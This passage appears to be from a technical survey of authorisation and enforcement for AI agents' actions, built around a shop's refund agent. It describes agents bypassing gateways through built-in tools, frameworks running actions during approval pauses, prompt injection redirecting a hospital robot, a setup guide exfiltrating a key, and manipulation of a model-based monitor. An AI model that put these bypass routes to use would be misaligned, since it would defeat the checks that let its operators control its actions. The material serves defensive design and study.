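People's approvals are often much broader than this. A coding assistant may ask whether it can use a tool and then remember the answer. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) includes such a policy in its experiments with simulated agents. Under that policy, approval of an operation can authorise later calls to it, even with different arguments or on a different resource. If a manager at the shop approved one $60 refund, the agent could later refund $600 on another order without asking.

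*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, is one of the stricter designs. When a reviewer approves a call, the system issues a permit for that operation with those exact arguments. The agent can use the permit only once and can't reuse it if the tool fails. Identical content needs new approval if it comes from a different source within the task. The ordinary policy also still applies, so a refund with a manager's approval would count towards the customer's daily limit.

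Exact approvals take up more of people's time. If the manager approves a $60 refund and the customer then asks for the $5 delivery charge too, the agent has to ask the manager again. For payments this is usually worthwhile. The manager's approval may need to last several hours, since the manager could be in a meeting, while the executor's verdict can expire in seconds. The decision point can keep the approval in its own database and issue a short-lived verdict when the agent is ready to pay. The approval should contain a hash of only the payload, because the frame's sequence number and timestamp will have changed by the time the agent pays.

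### Changes between the decision and the payment

An approval can match the request exactly and still be out of date. While the agent waits for a manager's approval, a colleague might refund the same lamp by telephone. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the facts change between the check and the action.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies the problem in AI agents. In one of its defences, a language model rewrites the user's request so that the agent confirms the facts immediately before acting. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the study tested this defence on 66 tasks, combined with monitoring for changed data and merging separate tool calls into one. The combination reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. Two-thirds of the flaws remained, so the shop shouldn't rely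 on a better prompt when the executor can check the order itself.

In He and Yu's design, the broker performs the check. An admission service first evaluates the agent's proposal and signs a certificate containing the permitted operation, the facts used in the decision, the policy version, a validity period and a nonce. In their example, the certificate allows an agent to open a firewall port for part of a network. If someone decommissions that part of the network before the agent uses the certificate, the broker rejects the certificate.

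The broker compares the facts at approval with the facts at execution:

```
Distance(Project(facts at approval), Project(facts now)) <= ε
```

*Project* selects the facts that matter to the action, *Distance* measures how much they have changed, and *ε* is the largest change the policy allows. For the refund, the relevant facts might be the order's status, the amount already refunded and the card used to pay. A telephone refund would change the amount already refunded from $0 to $40, so the executor would reject the approval. A new delivery note on the order shouldn't affect the approval.

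Choosing those facts takes care. He and Yu found that, with *ε* at zero, their broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, including some where only a description or label had changed. A busy shop that compared whole order records could refuse many legitimate refunds for similar reasons.

The broker also checks that the policy version and revocation epoch in the certificate match the current ones. Any change to the rules therefore sends pending proposals back for a new decision. The revocation epoch is a counter that an administrator can raise in an emergency to cancel every outstanding certificate at once. This is quick, but it can't cancel only the certificate for one suspicious refund.

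Each broker replica refreshes these numbers every five seconds. In He and Yu's tests, the replicas took up to 5.2 seconds to reject every old certificate after the revocation epoch was raised. An attacker could still use a cancelled certificate during that time. If a replica can't reach the revocation service, it rejects all requests once its stored numbers are more than five seconds old.

Comparing the facts accounts for much of the broker's delay. For a firewall change on Amazon's cloud, the broker added a median of 136.9 milliseconds, including 85.3 to read the current state. The shop can read its own order database much faster.

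He and Yu also sent the broker 1,000 replayed certificates and 1,000 requests that didn't match their certificates, and it rejected them all. These tests show that the checks were in place and worked, but not how the broker would fare against an attacker who looked for a way around the checks.

These checks leave some gaps. He and Yu note that cloud services can report old data for a while after a change. The facts can also change between the final check and the action. The nonce doesn't limit the temporary credential that the broker obtains for the action. On Amazon's cloud, that credential lasts at least 15 minutes, so the broker has to restrict what the credential can do.

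The shop can close the second gap for its own data. In one database transaction, the executor can lock the order, confirm that the refunded amount is still $0 and reserve $40 for this refund. It sends the payment only after the reservation succeeds. If a colleague's telephone refund goes through the same database, only one of the two reservations will succeed.

### Retries

Suppose the executor pays the $40 but its reply never reaches the SDK. The SDK then has no confirmation that the payment happened. If it sends the same message again, the replay check rejects it, and the rejection doesn't show whether the payment went through. If it starts again with a new request and a new approval, the customer may receive $80.

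An idempotency key prevents a retry from paying the same refund twice. The key identifies the refund the shop intends to make, while a nonce identifies one message about it. A retry has a new nonce but the same key, so the executor returns the result it stored under that key instead of paying again.

| What the executor receives | Response |
|---|---|
| A key it hasn't seen, with a valid approval | Pay and store the result |
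| A known key with the same refund | Return the stored result |
| A known key with a different amount, order or card | Refuse |

The key must not come from the model or from a compromised application, because either could generate a new key for the same refund. The shop could derive the key from a damage claim in its order system. If two lamps in order 1187 arrived broken, the customer would have two claims and could receive two refunds.

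Preventing replays and reused approvals matters more with AI agents because they often try again when a result is unclear. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and password changes, and made the outcome uncertain in one of four ways. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, including 58% of runs where the confirmation got lost and 46% of runs with a timeout. The rate would be much lower in ordinary use because most tool calls return a clear result.

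Single-use approvals don't prevent these duplicates if the agent can get another approval. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user approves a $500 transfer once. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, receives a new token and transfers another $500. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, since one user decision produced two transfers even though each token was used only once.

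Their system, CapLease, keeps a record of the user's decision that doesn't depend on any token. Each permitted use goes through three steps:

1. **Issue.** The system creates one record for the action and the user's confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record.
2. **Prepare.** Before the tool runs, the system atomically marks the record as prepared and assigns it an idempotency key. If two workers try at once, only one succeeds.
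3. **Commit.** The tool returns a receipt with the same key, and the system marks the record as complete.

After a crash, the system finds the prepared record and calls the tool again with the same key. If the payment has already gone through, the payment service returns the earlier result. This works only if the service honours the key. When Xu and colleagues used a service that didn't, they got duplicate effects.

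In 282 matched test workflows, an earlier system with single-use grants always rejected a second use of the same grant but always allowed a fresh grant. CapLease rejected both. An ordinary server database with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored record, not a special token. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

CapLease has to detect when two differently worded calls would have the same effect, or the agent could accidentally get a second record. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. A damage claim number would make this easier for the shop, since the executor could ignore the wording.

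The broker that He and Yu describe also gives the cloud service an idempotency key, computed from the certificate's identifier and nonce. They simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 that occurred before the call to the cloud service, the broker made no change. In the other 25, it used the key to find out what had happened and avoided making any change twice.

If a service can't look up an earlier call, the broker treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for a new one. The new certificate would have a different identifier and nonce, and therefore a different idempotency key, so the service couldn't recognise a duplicate. The admission service would have to detect that the change had already happened. An idempotency key based on the damage claim would stay the same when the certificate changed.

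### Tool calls in aiAuthZ

The gateway in *aiAuthZ* uses a nonce to protect the user's message from replay. By default, it accepts timestamps within 300 seconds, and it inserts each nonce atomically into a shared store. If someone recorded the message "my lamp arrived cracked" and sent it again, the gateway would reject the copy.

The later tool call for the refund only repeats the identifier of the customer's latest verified message. The identifier works for a limited time, and a new message from the customer replaces it. It has to be reusable, because one complaint may require separate tool calls to look up the order, pay the refund and email a receipt.

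The paper describes no nonce or sequence number for tool calls, so the gateway does not limit each call to a single use. If the runtime submitted the $40 refund twice under the same message identifier, the gateway would evaluate both calls and could allow both.

The runtime's service token and transport security make this gap hard for an outsider to exploit. But it matters if the runtime is compromised, or if an honest agent retries after a timeout.

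The gateway's rate limits reduce the damage. A limit of 100 refunds an hour, for example, would stop a flood of refunds but not a second refund on order 1187.

The shop could fix this by adding the damage claim number to each refund call and having the gateway approve each claim only once. The agent could then make as many lookups as it needed under one message. In the default setup, the runtime carries out the action itself, so it could still use one approval for several payments. To prevent that, the program that makes the payment also has to check the claim number.

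## Making the verdict binding

The verdict is only advisory as long as the host application holds the payment key and can issue refunds without consulting the decision point, no matter how well the shop isolates it and protects the messages. To make the verdict binding, the shop needs complete mediation, which means every refund must pass the check before it can reach the payment service.

### A remote decision with cooperative enforcement

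Dobrin and Chmiel discuss the Microsoft Authorization Fabric, which properly separates the decision point but doesn't make its verdict binding. They describe the Fabric as a reference pattern from a Microsoft community blog post, not a product. It puts a decision point and an enforcement point behind one web address, protected by Microsoft's identity service, Entra. The pattern is based on the idea that permission to call an API doesn't settle whether a particular call is right for the business. For example, the shop's payment key permits refunds in general, but it can't show whether a $400 refund is right for order 1190.

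The agent's runtime, or an automation flow in the same trust domain, sends the Fabric a description of the action and waits for the answer. If the answer is "deny", the runtime is supposed to stop. The Fabric enforces only caller authentication. Its enforcement point isn't between the agent and the payment service, so it can't block a payment.

Under the pattern's guidance, builders should leave no path to a tool that bypasses the authorisation call. Dobrin and Chmiel, who publish a rival system, object that this is "a design instruction and not a structural guarantee". The criticism is a little harsh on a pattern, since a builder who follows the instruction does get a binding verdict. But following it is most of the work of making the verdict binding, and builders have to do that themselves.

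The gateway in *aiAuthZ* has the same limit in its default setup, where it returns a verdict and the runtime carries out the action. Kodathala tested it with two agent runtimes that kept their own built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without calling the gateway, so bypassing it required no attack.

### Frameworks that act before they stop

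An uncompromised application can also act without permission, even when its developers have asked for a pause. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six open-source agent frameworks. The tests used small scripted workflows without a language model, so any failure came from the framework.

The main finding is that pausing one action for approval doesn't stop the actions that the framework runs alongside it. For example, the shop's agent might propose a $60 refund, which needs a manager's approval, and in the same step an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund but sends the email. The manager may then reject a refund that the customer has already been promised.

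This happened in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human input only after the tool has run. Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. During the pause, all 577 actions in the same step ran, but none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

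Other controls failed too. Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action when a workflow resumed after approval. In several frameworks, a tool finished running after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. Khan calls these results a mismatch between what the controls' names imply and what they do, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

The everyday risk is harder to judge. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, but Khan had written the tasks to make the dangerous combination possible. In a separate benchmark of simulated customer service, 71 groups of calls included a consequential action, and none of those also included a harmless lookup. None of the 13 public reports of related failures that Khan collected describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding whether to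 approve it.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a small separate program that must approve each tool's action before the tool performs it. A wrapper of about 20 lines around the tool submits the action to SoundGate and performs it only if the reply is "release". With the wrapper in place, no action escaped in any of the 1,200 live runs. The framework may still start the email too early, but the wrapped tool can't send it without a release.

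However, the wrapper runs inside the host application, so the guarantee covers only wrapped tools. Khan says the main work in adopting SoundGate is finding every tool that needs a wrapper.

### Checking for overlapping tools

Software can do part of that search. *aiAuthZ* includes a command-line program that scans the configuration files of common agent runtimes and reports a failure if the gateway is registered alongside built-in shell, file or web tools that do the same work. The shop's deployment system could refuse to release a version that fails this check.

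Khan provides a program that scans source code for consequential functions called directly instead of through the wrapper. It misses calls inside third-party packages and calls that the application assembles at runtime. Dobrin and Chmiel make the build fail if a deployment lacks one of their kernel's enforcement layers.

These checks are good at catching accidents. If a developer adds a tool for goodwill credits and forgets to route it through the decision point, the shop finds out before any customer does. But the checks don't restrain the application once it is running, so a malicious package that loads later can still call the payment service. Kodathala therefore ranks the configuration check as the weakest of his three measures against bypass, below network restriction and a credential broker.

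### Restricting network routes

The second measure in *aiAuthZ* is a deployment profile that puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. The profile also gives the agent no access to the host machine's files. The agent may still have a built-in web tool, but the tool can reach only the gateway.

The shop's support agent therefore runs in a container that can't open a connection to the payment service. The agent still has to reach its language model. The shop can route that traffic through the gateway too, as Posta's arrangement does, or let the container connect to one more address, which then needs its own restrictions.

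Khan tested network restriction with all five Python frameworks. Each ran in an isolated network where SoundGate was the only reachable service, with scripted responses in place of a live model. The wrapped tools worked as before, and the operating system blocked an unwrapped tool's attempt to connect elsewhere. Khan also tested a filter that lets a program connect only to SoundGate's address without requiring a separate network.

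Restricting the network also makes it easier to notice when a developer forgets a wrapper. The unwrapped tool fails the first time someone uses it, which gives the developer a reason to investigate. Without the restriction, the tool would work normally and nobody would notice the missing check.

An agent can take some actions without a network connection. Suppose the shop's accounts team runs a nightly job that reads refunds from a shared folder and pays them. An agent that can write to the folder can cause a payment even if its network access is fully restricted.

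Khan therefore also tested a stand-in for an unwrapped tool, which tried to have an effect without the network in three ways: writing a file, contacting another local program and sharing memory. Without confinement, it succeeded at all three. Under a profile that made the operating system refuse these operations, it succeeded at none, while a request to SoundGate still got through.

The test confirms that the profile blocks the three kinds of operation it was written to block. It doesn't show how well the profile would work against an attacker who tried other kinds, and Khan excludes attackers who gain administrative rights or exploit a flaw in the operating system's kernel. The basic profile also blocks every file write, which would break many tools. A finer rule let a tool write only in its own working folder. All these mechanisms are specific to Linux.

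### Enforcement at the resource

The shop can also check the verdict where the action takes effect. If the shop runs its own refund service, that service can reject any request without a signed verdict for that exact refund. The check applies whichever tool or network route the request used, so it covers requests from a tool that someone forgot to wrap, a built-in tool or a malicious package.

The kernel by Dobrin and Chmiel combines a check in front of the resource with others nearer the agent, in four layers:

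| Layer | What it does | Failure it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Web server gate | The web server nginx asks for authorisation before it forwards a request | Requests that bypass the application, for example through an exposed debugging port |
| Application middleware | Checks every HTTP request to a protected function, as the main enforcement point | Ordinary requests without authorisation |
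| Dispatch hook | Checks again where the program calls each tool | Mistakes in the configuration of a particular function |
| Client SDK | Refuses locally when the kernel has been failing or unreachable | Actions during an outage |

The kernel's background program can report a skipped layer only after the action has happened, so it helps the shop investigate a wrong refund but doesn't prevent one.

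Dobrin and Chmiel say that their kernel differs from the Fabric, Galileo's Agent Control and Microsoft's toolkit because the agent can't choose whether to invoke it. That is more true of some layers than others. The dispatch hook and the client SDK act when the application makes a call. If they run in the host application's process, hostile code there could skip them, much as it could remove a Galileo decorator. The web server gate runs in a separate program, but its verdict is binding only if the refund service accepts no connections from anywhere else.

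The kernel's strongest claim therefore depends on the network around it. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the deployment must leave no other path, and they assume in their threat model that the operator's infrastructure is trustworthy. The Fabric's guidance for builders includes the same condition. The kernel's advantage is that it supplies the gate and a build check, so builders have less to design and fewer steps to forget.

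A verdict is hard to enforce at the resource when someone else owns the resource. Most shops pay refunds through an outside company, which will accept any well-formed request with a valid key and won't check verdicts from the shop's decision point.

### Keeping the key in a broker

In that case the shop has to control which programs have the payment key. A credential broker holds secrets and uses them for a caller only after the decision point has authorised the action. The executor in the earlier examples is a credential broker if it is the only program that has the key.

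*aiAuthZ* ranks its broker as the strongest of its measures. Secrets exist only on the gateway. The agent refers to a secret by a named placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real value after authorising the call. A tool that bypasses the gateway may reach the outside service, but it has no key to present.

Dobrin and Chmiel make a related objection to a March 2026 IETF draft that would use OAuth, a common system for delegating access, to authorise agents' actions. OAuth gives the client program a token, and the client decides when to use it. Dobrin and Chmiel accept this for identifying an agent but not for authorising its actions, because the agent would hold the credential meant to restrain it. A broker avoids this problem by keeping the token away from the agent.

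With the broker in place, and with a network rule that lets only the broker contact the payment service, the refund for the cracked lamp goes as follows:

1. The SDK sends the decision point the request to refund $40 on order 1187.
2. The decision point checks the limit, the order's owner and the daily total. It returns a signed "allow" that expires in 30 seconds, on condition that the customer gets a receipt.
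3. The SDK passes the request and the verdict to the broker.
4. The broker checks the signature, the request hash, the audience and the expiry time. It records the approval identifier as used and reserves the $40 in the order database.
5. The broker builds the payment call from the approved request, adds the key and sends the call.
6. The payment service pays. The broker emails the receipt and returns the result to the SDK without the key.

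The broker is now the enforcement point, so the broker, and no longer the SDK, has to understand the condition about the receipt.

Suppose the malicious package from the earlier examples controls the host application. It can ignore a denial, but the application can't make the payment itself. If it skips the decision point, the broker refuses the request because there is no verdict to check. It can't contact the payment service directly because it has neither a route nor a key. It can still request a $40 refund that the policy permits, and it may supply false facts that the decision point doesn't verify. In those cases, the policy's limits contain the loss.

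The broker must send each secret only to the service it belongs to, because a caller that could choose the destination could have the secret sent elsewhere. The broker must also remove the secret from any error message or log it returns. It should offer narrow operations, such as "refund this order", because a broker that forwarded any request to the payment service would give the application most of the access the secret provides, even if the application never saw the secret.

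The shop should also replace the payment key when it introduces the broker. Otherwise, any copy of the old key left in the application's settings, a backup or a developer's notes would still work. Staff who can issue refunds through the payment company's website can also bypass the broker, so the shop has to control that access separately.

A broker protects only actions that need a secret. Deleting a local file or writing to the accounts team's shared folder may not need one, so the network and file restrictions are still useful. They also limit the damage if a key leaks, and the broker does the same if someone opens a network route by mistake.

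### When no valid verdict arrives

Once nothing can happen without a verdict, the shop has to decide what to do when it doesn't get one. It should usually fail closed:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| No verdict arrives within the time limit | Refuse. The verdict's expiry time prevents its use much later |
| The reply is malformed or contains an unknown decision | Refuse and record the reply |
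| The signature or request hash is wrong | Refuse and alert someone, since this may be an attack |
| The result is NotApplicable or Indeterminate | Refuse |
| The verdict is "allow" with an unfamiliar condition | Refuse |
| The verdict was valid, but the payment service doesn't reply | Look up the result under the idempotency key before doing anything else |

In the last case, unlike the others, the money may already have moved. A timeout in the agent framework doesn't show whether it has, because Khan found that a tool can finish after the framework reports a timeout.

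Khan tested several of these failures in SoundGate. When the gate had never started, the wrapper refused and the tool's code didn't run. When Khan killed the gate mid-session, the wrapper refused the next action. After a restart, new actions went through, and the gate still recognised an action it had released before the crash. In a separate test, Khan sent the gate 180,000 malformed messages, and none produced a release. Dobrin and Chmiel report six tests of their client, which refused actions after server errors, timeouts and forged replies.

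Malformed replies are more common when a language model makes the decision. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter that uses a model to check a developer's prompt for passwords and confidential material before a coding agent receives it. The filter is designed to block the prompt if there is a timeout, a network error, an unrecognised decision or a reply that isn't valid JSON.

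In their main test, however, 93 of 927 replies were not valid JSON, and a fallback routine extracted a decision from them, so the reported results don't come from the strict rule. The filter wrongly blocked 3% of harmless prompts. That figure would have been about 13% if the malformed replies were spread evenly and the filter had blocked them all. A rate that high would tempt an operator to loosen the rule, so it is better to make malformed replies rare. A decision point that evaluates fixed rules can produce its reply with ordinary code and should almost never get the format wrong.

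A verdict can also be missing because a person hasn't answered. If the manager who must approve a $60 refund is on holiday, the request could wait indefinitely. Khan tested a helper program that rejects a waiting action after a deadline, set to half a second in the test. A valid approval that arrived later had no effect. The shop might set the deadline at four hours and have a colleague contact the customer if the manager misses it.

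### Start-up, overload and the circuit breaker

Dobrin and Chmiel use systemd and Kubernetes to prevent the agent from starting without the kernel. This catches a configuration mistake early, because an agent with the wrong kernel address never begins work.

For the shop's agent, the start-up rule is broader than necessary. If the agent restarts while the kernel is down, customers can't find out when a parcel will arrive, although that lookup needs no authorisation. The shop could let the agent start with lookups only, as long as the broker refuses every refund until the decision point is available. When the broker holds the payment key, the agent's start-up check no longer has to prevent payments.

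The decision point needs its own start-up rules. Before accepting requests, SoundGate reads its log to recover the record of which actions it has already released or cancelled. In Khan's design, it ignores an incomplete final entry, which a crash can leave behind, but does not start if an earlier entry is damaged. Starting with a damaged log might let an old action through again. The drawback is that every action waits until an operator repairs the log.

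An overloaded decision point may answer some requests after their time limit, and callers that retry, as agents often do, add to the load. An attacker who can reach the service might also flood it. The decision point should limit how many requests it holds and refuse the rest. No component should respond to a long queue by skipping the check.

A circuit breaker helps here. It is code on the caller's side that stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing. The name comes from electrical circuits, so "closed" means that requests flow:

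| State | When the SDK may contact the kernel |
|---|---|
| Closed | At any time |
| Open, after repeated failures | Only when a waiting period has passed |
| Half-open, while testing whether the kernel has recovered | Only if no other trial request is in progress |

Whenever the breaker blocks a request, the SDK refuses the refund immediately, so customers don't wait for a timeout and the kernel has time to recover. Many web services instead use circuit breakers to return a default or stored answer during an outage. Here, a default of "allow" would let requests bypass the policy whenever the decision point was down.

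Dobrin and Chmiel's tests indicate that the client already refuses after every failed call. If it does, there should be no period in which actions go unprotected, and the breaker's benefit is speed, although they say it shortens such a period. They haven't yet measured the load at which the kernel starts refusing requests, or confirmed that it always refuses them when overloaded.

### What the kernel's proofs establish

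Dobrin and Chmiel give two machine-checked proofs to support their claim that the kernel fails closed. Unlike tests, which cover only the cases someone thought to try, these proofs cover every case within their scope, so their value depends on how much that scope includes.

The first uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Dobrin and Chmiel wrote a simplified model of the gate and stated the following property:

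```
for every state:
  (gate_ok and fail_closed_config) implies (allow and not transport_error)
```

In the refund example, if the operator has configured the gate to fail closed and it lets the payment through, then the verdict was "allow" and the messages arrived without an error. Z3 proved that no state in the model breaks this rule. A second check confirmed that the model also contains a configuration that fails open, which the theorem does not cover.

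A model can differ from the program it represents, so the second proof examines the program. It uses Kani, a tool that checks Rust code against every possible input within set bounds. Dobrin and Chmiel moved the circuit breaker's decision into one small function with three inputs: the breaker's state, whether the waiting period has passed, and whether a trial request is in progress. Kani confirmed that the function permits a call only under the conditions in the table above. The working program calls this function, so the proof applies to the code that runs.

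The function is very small. Three states and two yes-or-no inputs give

```
3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases
```

and Dobrin and Chmiel also supply an ordinary test that tries all twelve. For this function, the test and the proof establish the same fact. The function also decides only whether the SDK may contact the kernel. Whether the customer gets $40 depends on code that comes later.

That later code includes policy evaluation, the signing and checking of verdicts, and the log. Dobrin and Chmiel have tested these parts but not proved them correct. They believe the proofs settle that the kernel fails closed under load, but they leave open whether an overloaded client still has accurate information about the kernel's state. If the breaker's inputs are out of date, a correct function can give the wrong answer. Neither proof covers complete mediation, because a payment that never passes through the gate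 is outside both the model and the function.

Khan verified a larger part of SoundGate, namely the rules for holding, releasing, rejecting and cancelling actions. One tool checked all of the roughly 75 million reachable states of a model with four runs and three actions. Khan then ran 12 million random operations on both the model and the real program and found no differences. This is a strong test, but it doesn't prove that the two always agree.

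Randomised testing also exposed a bug that could release the same action twice, and model checking found another in which the gate recorded a released action as rejected. Finding such bugs may be the most practical reason to verify a decision point. Khan states that the guarantees hold only for actions that go through the gate, so the shop would still need the network restrictions and the broker.

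### When refusal is harmful

A system that fails closed stops working whenever its decision point does. If the shop's decision point is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the agent can't pay refunds for about 43 minutes a month. The shop can tolerate this, since a customer can usually wait an hour for a $40 refund. But a company whose agent restarts failed servers might suffer more from an outage of the decision point than from most of the mistakes the decision point prevents.

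Running several copies of the decision point makes outages rarer. Khan built a version of SoundGate with three copies that must agree, which adds some delay and extra code that the proofs don't cover. Khan also tested whether the gate interfered with normal work, using 20 simulated retail conversations. The agent attempted 20 changes to customers' records, and all went through. The test approved every change automatically, so it shows only that no malfunction in the gate blocked legitimate work, not how often a strict policy would refuse something it should allow.

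The objection is stronger for machines that move, because refusing every command may leave a robot blocking a corridor or pressing on something it should release. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this in a design for robots that take their plans from a language model.

In the AuthGuard-R example, a hospital robot has orders to carry medicine to Nurse Station 101. An operator signs a mission description that lists the permitted actions, objects and places. On the way, the robot's camera captures a notice with instructions to deliver everything to Station 103, and the model changes its plan. The new route is physically safe, so a safety check alone would accept it. AuthGuard-R compares each action with the signed mission and rejects the new destination. The robot's controller acts only if both the authorisation check and a separate safety check accept the action.

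For ordinary mission actions, AuthGuard-R fails closed on invalid signatures, missing fields, out-of-date information and internal errors. If the authorisation program crashes, the controller must not carry out the model's unchecked command. But a separate policy authorises a few emergency actions in advance:

- stop moving
- release dangerous force
- return to a marked safe position
- ask a person for help

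The robot may use each one only under narrow conditions. It can therefore reach a safer state without a new verdict, but it can't continue the delivery.

Choosing these actions is hard because an attacker may try to trigger them. Chepuri and Srivastava cite attacks that use false warnings to keep a robot stopped. They made a related mistake in an early test of their own prototype. The signed policy was supposed to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they had left that condition out, so the gate accepted the model's proposal to return to base. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

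In Chepuri and Srivastava's main experiments, two language models followed an injected change to the mission in 109 of 240 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. Those trials tested the authorisation check, while the emergency policy is still only a design. The researchers leave tests in a simulator and with robot control software to future work.

The shop can apply the same idea at much lower risk. While the decision point is down, the agent could record the complaint about the lamp, tell the customer that the refund is waiting for review, and pass the case to a person. Paying refunds automatically during an outage would be worse, even with a $10 limit, because it would give an attacker a reason to cause outages. The shop's list should include only actions that it could accept an attacker triggering on purpose.

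## What isolation leaves open

Suppose the shop runs the decision point under a separate account, authenticates messages, checks for replays, and gives the payment key only to a broker. It can still issue a wrong refund if the request is untrue, the rules are mistaken, permitted actions serve a harmful purpose, or an attacker takes over the decision point.

### Authentic requests that are untrue

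Customer 552's lamp arrived intact, but the application sends the decision point a request that lists it as cracked on arrival. The customer may have lied, the model may have misread her message, or a malicious package may have inserted a false complaint. The HMAC tag is valid in all three cases because the application did send the request.

A request can also be true but incomplete. If the warehouse has already sent a replacement lamp and the application leaves that out, the decision point may approve a refund that it would otherwise refuse.

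The broker builds the payment from the approved request, so the application can't get approval for a $40 refund and then make a $400 one. The application can still give false information about anything that doesn't appear in the payment, such as the reason for it. The shop's best defence is to have the decision point look up facts in records that the application can't edit. The warehouse system will have a record of the replacement lamp, but no database shows whether the first lamp was cracked, so the shop has to ask for a photograph, wait for the return, or accept some small losses.

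Lookups work for a support agent with a few narrow actions, but less well for an agent that runs programs. Suppose the shop installs an outside supplier's tool for checking whether an order qualifies for a refund. The decision point approves the check on order 1187. The tool performs the check, but it also reads the shop's customer file and sends it to the supplier's server. A network rule might block the transfer, unless the tool needs internet access to perform the check.

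### Watching effects

Three systems published in 2026 examine what a program does and rely much less on how the agent describes it.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts the system calls of a coding agent's tools before the operating system carries them out. A fixed list settles routine calls, such as loading a shared library. For the rest, a language model called the arbiter judges whether each call is necessary for the task and safe. Its instructions are to deny anything unsafe and to require more certainty about safety when a call seems less necessary. In one test, a tool presented as a software patch validator also tried to delete a system password file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent finished its task. The arbiter would probably also deny the supplier's tool's request to send customer data to an unfamiliar server during an eligibility check.

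*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each of the agent's commands in a throwaway sandbox, where file changes go to a temporary layer and a local proxy holds network requests. It translates the system calls into simpler actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks those against the policy. It makes the file changes permanent, or forwards a request, only if the policy permits every action so far. The supplier's tool would show up as an upload of the customer file, which a rule can forbid whatever the tool is called.

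*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole agent in a small virtual machine. A monitor on the host controls the agent's working files and network traffic. It can release an effect, block it, or hold it while the agent continues working.

Holding is useful when a step is ambiguous at first. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an untrusted setup guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate guides do the same, so Kairos holds the new file and lets the agent continue. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, Kairos blocks the transfer and discards the script.

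Kairos could hold a refund in a similar way and give the agent a stand-in reply. It would have to settle the refund before any message based on that reply left the virtual machine. Otherwise, the customer might read that her money was on its way when it wasn't.

### What the monitors have to infer

A monitor in a separate process can record that the agent read a file and later sent some data. It can't observe how the model used the file or why it sent the data, so each system infers both.

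Kairos infers where a value came from by matching text. If the shop's policy trusts the order database, the card number in a refund to the stored card matches one Kairos has already read from a trusted source, so the policy can release the payment without further review. A card number that appears only in a customer's message matches no trusted source, so Kairos defers the decision to an "oracle", which can be a language model or a person.

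When Kairos compares values, it ignores differences in capitalisation and spacing but no others. If the policy required the amount to come from a trusted source, "40" in the payment wouldn't match "40.00" in the database, and Kairos would defer a legitimate refund. Errors that can allow unsafe actions are more serious. An attacker's value that happens to equal a trusted one passes as trusted, and Kairos may not detect sensitive data that the agent has rewritten.

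Hempel and colleagues therefore guarantee only confinement, meaning that no effect leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, provided the host, the monitor and the isolation work correctly. They don't guarantee that the monitor releases only the right effects. For that, they assume that the agent doesn't disguise the values it handles, and they can only measure how well the monitor does.

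If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the two have nothing in common. This avoids missing a transfer among the operations it traces, but it also blocks harmless work. For example, some commands search an entire disk and open secret files along the way, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

AgentBouncer relies on a model's judgement of purpose, and the arbiter sometimes lacks the facts to judge. It receives the name of a file that a program tries to change but not the new text. One group of 20 attacks added malicious code to a file that runs whenever a user opens a terminal, and 5 succeeded. The arbiter may also approve code that does no harm until an automated build runs it the next day.

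To save time, AgentBouncer reuses its decisions within a task. This can fail if a script changes after the arbiter has approved it, though the changed script still needs new system calls to do damage. The arbiter can also be manipulated because it reads the user's task and the agent's stated reason for each tool call. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for other attacks, although most of those successes involved actions that weren't clearly harmful.

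The three systems' main results come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking:

| System | Main result | Limit of the test |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer | Successful attacks fell from 99.41% to 10.59% of 340 | One coding agent |
| Kairos | Successful attacks fell from 47.0% to 2.7% on the AgentDojo benchmark | Simulated tools, with no real virtual-machine boundary |
| Tether | It blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs | Excludes attacks through channels it can't trace and attacks that break no data-flow rule |

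The Kairos result is limited because the policy in the test could use each tool's name and the role of each argument. At a real boundary, it could use only files and network requests, so it could express fewer rules and would have to leave more to the oracle. Tether's result may also be somewhat too favorable, because Sistla and colleagues refined their policy by running it on traces from the benchmarks.

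The shop's support agent can't run code, so record lookups and the broker are probably more worthwhile for it than any of these monitors. A monitor may make more sense if the shop's developers use a coding agent. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds to a coding task, which is tolerable for unattended work but far too long for a customer waiting in a chat.

### Wrong rules and wrong facts

A decision point can follow its policy and still approve the wrong refund. If the policy has no rule about replacements, the decision point may approve a refund for a customer who has already received a replacement lamp. If the order database lists the wrong card, the refund goes to the wrong person.

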